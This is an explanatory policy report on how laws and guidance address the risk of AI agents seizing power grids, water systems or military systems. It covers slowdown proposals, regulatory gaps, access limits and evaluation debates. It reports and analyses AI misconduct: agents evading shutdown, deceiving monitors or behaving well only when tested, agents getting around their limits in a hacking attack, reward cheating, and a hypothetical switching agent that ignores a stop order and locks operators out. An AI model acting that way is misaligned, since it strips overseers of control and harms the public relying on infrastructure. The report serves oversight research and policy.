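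Many of these people run the research they want to slow. Amodei argued for a slowdown again in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and also called for mandatory safety rules. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) asks for stronger safeguards and international coordination, yet his company still plans to automate AI research by 2028. These positions are compatible if each company fears that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead.

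OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define the limits. If a model gave the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ before seeing each one, its perplexity is

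exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it gave each token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, which is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and people can use it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make an agent much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. It can also teach a model to cheat when the tasks are badly designed,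 so a limit on perplexity alone might encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The scope of that ban would be hard to define, because OpenAI's researchers already use AI agents every day.

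### Competition, antitrust law and verification

Competition is the most common objection to slowing down. If the leading companies stopped completely while everyone else continued as before, open-weight models would catch up with them in hacking ability in about 6 to 7 months. If the leaders continued at half speed, it would take 12 to 14 months. A few companies could therefore slow down for a while before rivals caught up, but a longer slowdown would need to include those rivals, some of them in China. The rivals might also slow down without an agreement if they depend on copying the leaders' methods.

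Some investors suspect that the leaders want rules that would protect them from competitors or restrict open-weight models. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on new models would suit a company that already has the best one. But it doesn't explain why so many employees signed the letter, or make the July attacks less serious.

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which generally forbids them to restrict output together. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed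 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government order would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another.

If chip sales kept growing at the current rate during a one-year pause, companies would come out of it with far more computing power, and capabilities might then jump. Safety researchers would spend the year studying existing models, and their findings might not apply to stronger ones. The year would be most useful for work that doesn't depend on the next model, such as securing utilities and practising manual control.

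Verification may be the hardest problem. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but inspectors can't tell from outside what the chips are doing. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use dropped by only about 2%, so the change would probably have been hard to detect from outside.

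A limit on the most capable models might therefore move research elsewhere without slowing it much. To prevent that, an agreement would have to cover how companies use all their computing power, and rivals would need a way to check compliance without seeing one another's secrets. The Singapore Consensus suggests building such checks into hardware, but lists this as a subject for research.

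## Are laws and best-practice documents an adequate response?

Laws and best-practice documents are not yet an adequate response to the risk that an AI will seize infrastructure or weapons. The most relevant advice for power and water companies is voluntary, regulators wrote the binding rules for power grids without AI agents in mind, and armed forces mostly make their own rules. But much of the advice is sensible, and governments could make the most useful parts compulsory without waiting for better science.

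### Power and water

A best-practice document is published guidance that has no legal force. The most detailed one on AI in power stations and waterworks is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. The agencies advise operators to limit an AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also prefer sending data out of the control network to letting an AI reach into it. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these facilities.

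The agencies are mostly concerned with AI that fails or that attackers manipulate. They warn about models that become less accurate, invent data or leave staff unable to work by hand, as happens to the managers of the hypothetical grid scheduler. They do not discuss an AI that resists being turned off.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five English-speaking countries published jointly in May, comes closer to addressing that danger. The agencies warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown, or behave well only because they are being tested. In one example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. A utility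 that followed this advice literally would not let an agent operate switches. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August, after an incident in which an agent acted against its user's wishes.

In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it would write more guidance, a set of risk-management practices for infrastructure operators "to consider". Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, list the AI uses these practices might cover, such as agents that respond to cyberattacks and software that keeps a power system stable. They also asked operators where existing guidance falls short.

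North American power grids also have binding security rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability, drafts them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. According to FERC, the standards specify results and let each company decide how to achieve them. Because of this flexibility, the rules still apply when a company adopts new technology, but they set no specific limit on what an AI agent may do.

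The standards are strictest for computers whose failure could do the most damage to the grid. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved new basic protections for the "low-impact" computers at smaller sites, because an attacker might use many of them at once. For example, companies will have to verify remote users' identities. That would help against many AI agents trying to break in at once, but not against an agent to which the company had given a login.

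NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim told the American Public Power Association that the industry is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". A growing share of the equipment that matters to the grid is outside NERC's stricter categories. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a possible parallel set of standards for cloud services and outside suppliers. An AI agent would probably run on its supplier's computers, so those standards could matter more than the existing rules.

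Laws and best-practice documents will take time. NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve rules for virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, about 44 months after the request, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). If the length of hacking task that an AI can finish alone doubled every eight months, the slower of the British AI Security Institute's two estimates, it would grow about 45-fold in that time.

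### AI developers

The European Union's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

A developer can show that it complies by signing the voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Stix and colleagues note that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that signatories must assess and mitigate. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer must report the incident within two days. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company.

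A separate part of the Act covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. People must be able to oversee such a system and stop it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so an AI's control of a power grid might never count if it kept the power on, even for two years. A definition based on the cost of damage would also exclude this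 case.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It hurt nobody, but SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

The federal government has its own framework for testing leading models, which follows a June 2026 executive order and gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order describes the framework as voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. But in October, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

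Outsiders can't judge whether this framework covers loss of control. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for information and received 132 pages of records. But Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what the framework contains. A secret standard might still stop a dangerous release, but other developers can't learn from it, and utilities can't tell what the government has checked.

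Congress has considered going further. A bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. The bill defines loss of control very broadly, including any case where an AI goes beyond the scope its operators intended in harmful ways.

### Armed forces

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would still cover a general-purpose model that a company also sells to civilians, but not a targeting system that an army built on that model.

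The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. People must also be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

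The directive addresses part of the danger, but it doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so it leaves out the self-copying military agents that Dubber and Lazar consider most dangerous. It covers weapons that select and attack targets, but not software that ranks targets or drafts orders for people to approve. Maven is that kind of software, and an AI that controlled an army by issuing plausible orders might be too. The Pentagon also checks its own compliance, with a much smaller weapons-testing office than it had in 2024.

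Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group since 2017. The group was due to finish its work on the elements of a possible agreement, including what human control should mean, by the end of 2026. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a General Assembly committee's resolution in favour of the talks, and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result, and there is still no treaty.

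| Law or document | Legal force | Whom it reaches | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and allies, 2025 | Advisory | Infrastructure operators | AI failure and overdependence, but not resistance to shutdown |
| Five-country guidance on agents, 2026 | Advisory | Organisations that build or use agents | Yes, as misaligned goals and deception |
| Planned NIST practices | Advisory | Infrastructure operators | Not mentioned in the plan |
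| CIP standards | Binding | Companies that own or run the main North American grid | Not by name |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Developers that offer models in the EU | Yes, as a systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | Yes, by name |
| EU AI Act, safety components | Binding once it applies | Suppliers and users of AI in utilities | People must be able to stop the system |
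| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large AI developers | Yes, if someone is killed or injured |
| US federal testing framework | Officially voluntary | Developers of leading models | Unknown |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | People who develop or use American weapons | People must be able to deactivate a weapon |
| UN talks | No treaty | Nobody yet | Under discussion |

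### A utility lets an AI agent operate switches

Suppose an American company that runs high-voltage lines buys an AI agent and lets it open and close switches at 300 substations. The agent runs on its supplier's computers. The company has ignored the guidance on low-risk tasks, but nobody checks whether companies follow it, and there is no penalty if they don't.

The CIP standards do apply, but they require background checks and training for people with access to important control systems, and the company has to decide how to treat an agent that can have neither in the usual sense. A commentary on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, reports that some people want the rules to treat agents like vetted staff. The commentator strongly disagrees, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it, and thinks an agent should never control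 equipment that operates or monitors the main grid.

That view is sensible, but it isn't the law. A separate reliability standard requires certified human operators in the control room, but the company could still have just one, watching an agent that acts faster than anyone can follow.

Regional bodies under NERC would audit the company about every three years and expect it to report its own violations in between. An agent that made a decision every five minutes would make about 315,000 between audits. If the company broke the rules, it would have to correct the problem and could face a penalty of more than $1 million per violation per day. The AI's supplier would face none of this directly, because the standards bind only the companies that own or run the grid.

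Now suppose the agent ignores an order to stop and locks the operators out for two hours. The company would have to report the event, because a reliability standard covers any complete loss of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes at a staffed control centre. It is less clear whether the event would also count as a cybersecurity incident, because NERC's definition refers to a malicious act or suspicious event, and this agent had permission to be there. The company might describe the lockout as a software fault, and other utilities using the same agent might not learn what had happened.

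The developer might not have to report anything. California's rule on loss of control would not apply because nobody was hurt. Irreversible disruption triggers the EU code's two-day reporting deadline, but two hours without control is not irreversible.

The same decision would have different consequences elsewhere.

| Who lets an agent operate equipment | Main rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
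|---|---|---|---|
| American high-voltage company | CIP and reliability standards | Regional bodies, NERC and FERC | Corrective plan and possible daily penalties |
| American waterworks serving more than 3,300 people | Must assess its risks and have an emergency plan | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Orders and possible fines |
| European electricity supplier, if the agent is a safety component | EU AI Act, once those rules apply | National authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
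| American military base that runs its own grid | The Pentagon's own security rules; Directive 3000.09 does not cover switches | The Pentagon | Internal action |

Water systems have the weakest protection. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check water companies' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but withdrew the requirement after several states and industry groups sued. A water company could therefore let an AI agent run a town's pumps without needing outside approval.

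### Do organisations follow the rules?

Nobody has published figures on how many utilities follow the guidance on AI agents, and the guidance doesn't require them to report. Evidence from similar rules suggests compliance would be uneven.

In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic legal requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. Some still used default passwords. Since so many systems failed to meet legal requirements, voluntary advice may well do worse.

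Power companies face more enforcement. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards. Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* finds that penalties under NERC's other standards, which cover how companies plan and operate the grid, are rising per violation and in total. Regulators could be stricter or violations could be worse, so the increase doesn't show whether compliance has improved.

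Incident reports are just as hard to interpret. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident in 2025, continuing a decline (RTO Insider, 2026). There may have been few incidents that year, but the figure covers only events that a company noticed and judged to meet the definition. The hypothetical two-hour lockout might not have been counted. Speakers at an industry workshop in Texas warned that companies can comply with the standards and still not be secure.

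AI developers have a mixed record of keeping their own promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting models from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. These scores may be too low because a company could have good security that the public can't check.

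Even under a binding law, what a company must do can be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 holds each company to a framework that the company itself writes, so a vague framework is harder to violate.

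### Limiting what an AI can reach

Apollo Research has proposed a way to reduce the risk without first working out what an AI wants or how capable it is. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling three things outside the model:

- its deployment context, meaning what people use it for and where;
- its affordances, meaning the tools, connections and other opportunities it has to affect the world;
- its permissions, meaning what people authorise it to do with them.

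For the agent that operates switches, the company would start with the deployment context. A power grid is high-stakes, so the company would study how a mistake might spread. Opening one line could overload neighbouring lines, and other software might act on the agent's false readings. The company might decide at this point that the agent shouldn't do the job.

If the company went ahead, it would ask which affordances the agent needs. An agent that plans switching has to know the state of the network and send a plan to the control room, but it doesn't need a connection to the switches. The company would list everything each connection makes possible, including harmful uses it never intended, and remove any connection the task doesn't require.

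It would then set the permissions as low as the task allows. For example, the agent might be allowed only to read data, or to operate one substation after a certified operator had approved the plan. The operator on duty should not be able to extend these permissions without a second person's approval, because the agent might persuade the operator to grant more.

Limits like these can greatly reduce the damage. Suppose each of the 300 substations has six switches, and the agent can send ten commands a second. With unlimited permission, it could operate all 1,800 switches in three minutes. If separate equipment allowed it to operate only one substation every ten minutes, and staff needed 20 minutes to notice a problem and disconnect the agent, it could affect two or three substations. The company can test that equipment without knowing anything about the agent's motives.

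The method requires some science, because the limits have to hold against the AI. OpenAI's July agents got around theirs. A capable agent might find a weakness in the equipment that limits it, so the company should keep that equipment simple and have outsiders test it by attacking it. Securing the equipment is easier than proving that the agent can be trusted, but it becomes harder as agents get better at hacking.

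Commercial pressure is probably the bigger problem. An agent that can only make suggestions saves less money than one that acts, and every month without an accident makes the limits look less necessary. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI wider access over time. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could get everything it needs to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. A malfunction could be that trigger, so solving alignment would not completely remove the danger.

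They therefore want governments to add policies on acceptable uses, emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and monitoring by both people and AI. Their own method is voluntary, like the rest of the guidance, and the organisations most tempted to give an AI broad access may be the least likely to follow it.

### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

Many proposals would require outside experts to verify that a model is safe. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Cotra thinks this is premature. AI companies don't make claims about loss of control precise enough to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

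The hypothetical switching agent illustrates her point. An inspector could check its developer's claim that the agent has no connection to the switches, but would not know what result would disprove a claim that it had "strong safeguards against misaligned behaviour".

Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to produce far more evidence before anyone tries to certify safety, and to publish as much of it as they can. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make it hard to share them privately. These documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and see whether it works.

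Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. An unsafe system could harm them as much as anyone, but they have less to gain from faster progress, so they might weigh safety against speed differently. It would also let people check the investigators' work. If an investigator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient toward the company.

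Her employer, METR, does this kind of investigation, so it could benefit if others took her advice. The advice would also expose METR's work to more criticism. She admits full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and companies will want to protect trade secrets.

Brookings warns that better access to the companies won't solve the problem alone. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still have no reliable test for whether a model would resist shutdown. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many doubts about the field's independence and its science.

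Another problem is that evaluators often get limited access and information and very little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A company could therefore give evaluators a few days with a restricted version of a model and argue that it had complied with the code.

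The timing of tests matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A rogue deployment, for example, could begin inside the company long before release. The federal framework provides access only in the last 30 days before release, which is a serious weakness. SB 53 does somewhat better because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

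Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has taken steps to become such an evaluator, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation. Evaluators who depend on a company for access or income may also hesitate to criticise it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that build and sell AI already play a leading part in designing and promoting evaluations, which serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A law that required audits but let each company choose its auditor could make this problem worse.

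Cotra's argument is strongest against laws that require an inspector to certify an AI as safe, and much weaker against laws that require facts, such as whether an agent can reach a switch or what happened when someone told it to stop.

### Rules that don't depend on better tests

A government could require utilities to report AI agents that disobey, isolate all agents from equipment they don't need, and keep people able to overrule them. An inspector could check all of this now. For example, the inspector could arrive unannounced, order the staff to disconnect the agent, and watch them run their part of the grid without it for eight hours. The drill would show whether the utility could manage without the agent, but not whether the agent was misaligned.

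Reports would also provide some of the evidence Cotra wants. If a utility had to report every time an agent ignored a stop order or tried to gain access it didn't have, regulators could compare the number of events with the number of agents in use. They could also warn others using the same model. For a reporting rule to cover the two-hour lockout, lawmakers would have to include agents that already have permission to use a system and remove any requirement that someone be hurt.

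*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should begin with rules that help people find and study risks. Waiting for very strong evidence can lead governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s used demands for better evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because scientists already had substantial evidence that smoking causes cancer, while no AI has ever seized critical infrastructure or military systems. It is a stronger argument for a duty to collect evidence than for a ban.

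Governments may already have some of the power they need. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law, including government purchasing law, authorizes stricter and more continuous evaluation. An agency could refuse to buy an agent unless its supplier agreed to independent tests before the sale and throughout the agent's use.

Utilities can use contracts in the same way. CISA and its partners suggest that utilities ask suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains, report signs that the AI might act improperly, and let the customer turn those features off. This advice is voluntary, but the terms become enforceable once both sides sign a contract that includes them. A large power company could probably insist on such terms, but a small waterworks might have to accept whatever the supplier offers. A powerful customer can also use contracts to weaken safeguards,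 as the Pentagon tried to do when it pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on fully autonomous weapons.

Best-practice documents sometimes become law. NERC's reliability rules were still voluntary at the time of the 2003 North American blackout. Congress responded in 2005 by making such rules enforceable, and FERC approved the first eight CIP security standards in January 2008. The industry's earlier work gave regulators something to build on, but the rules became binding only after a disaster, and the security standards came more than four years after it. This would be a poor model for regulating advanced AI, whose dangers might be irreversible.

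A government that acts too soon could make a bad test compulsory. If a law had treated Claude Mythos Preview's failure on the British Cooling Tower test as proof that such models could not reach industrial controls, the law would have been out of date within weeks, when a newer version passed. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both use the computing power that went into a model to help decide which developers have the strictest duties. Computing power is easy to measure, but a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model while staying below the limit.

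Detailed tests can become obsolete when a better model comes out, which is a good reason to keep them in guidance that experts can revise quickly and to put simpler duties into law. A requirement to be able to disconnect an AI agent and run the equipment by hand would not become outdated in this way. Enforcing it would take enough inspectors to visit sites, which many water regulators do not have. The military would be harder to bring under such a rule, because most laws exempt it and secrecy limits outside inspection. A legislature could still require the armed forces to hold regular exercises without AI and report the results to its members with security clearance.
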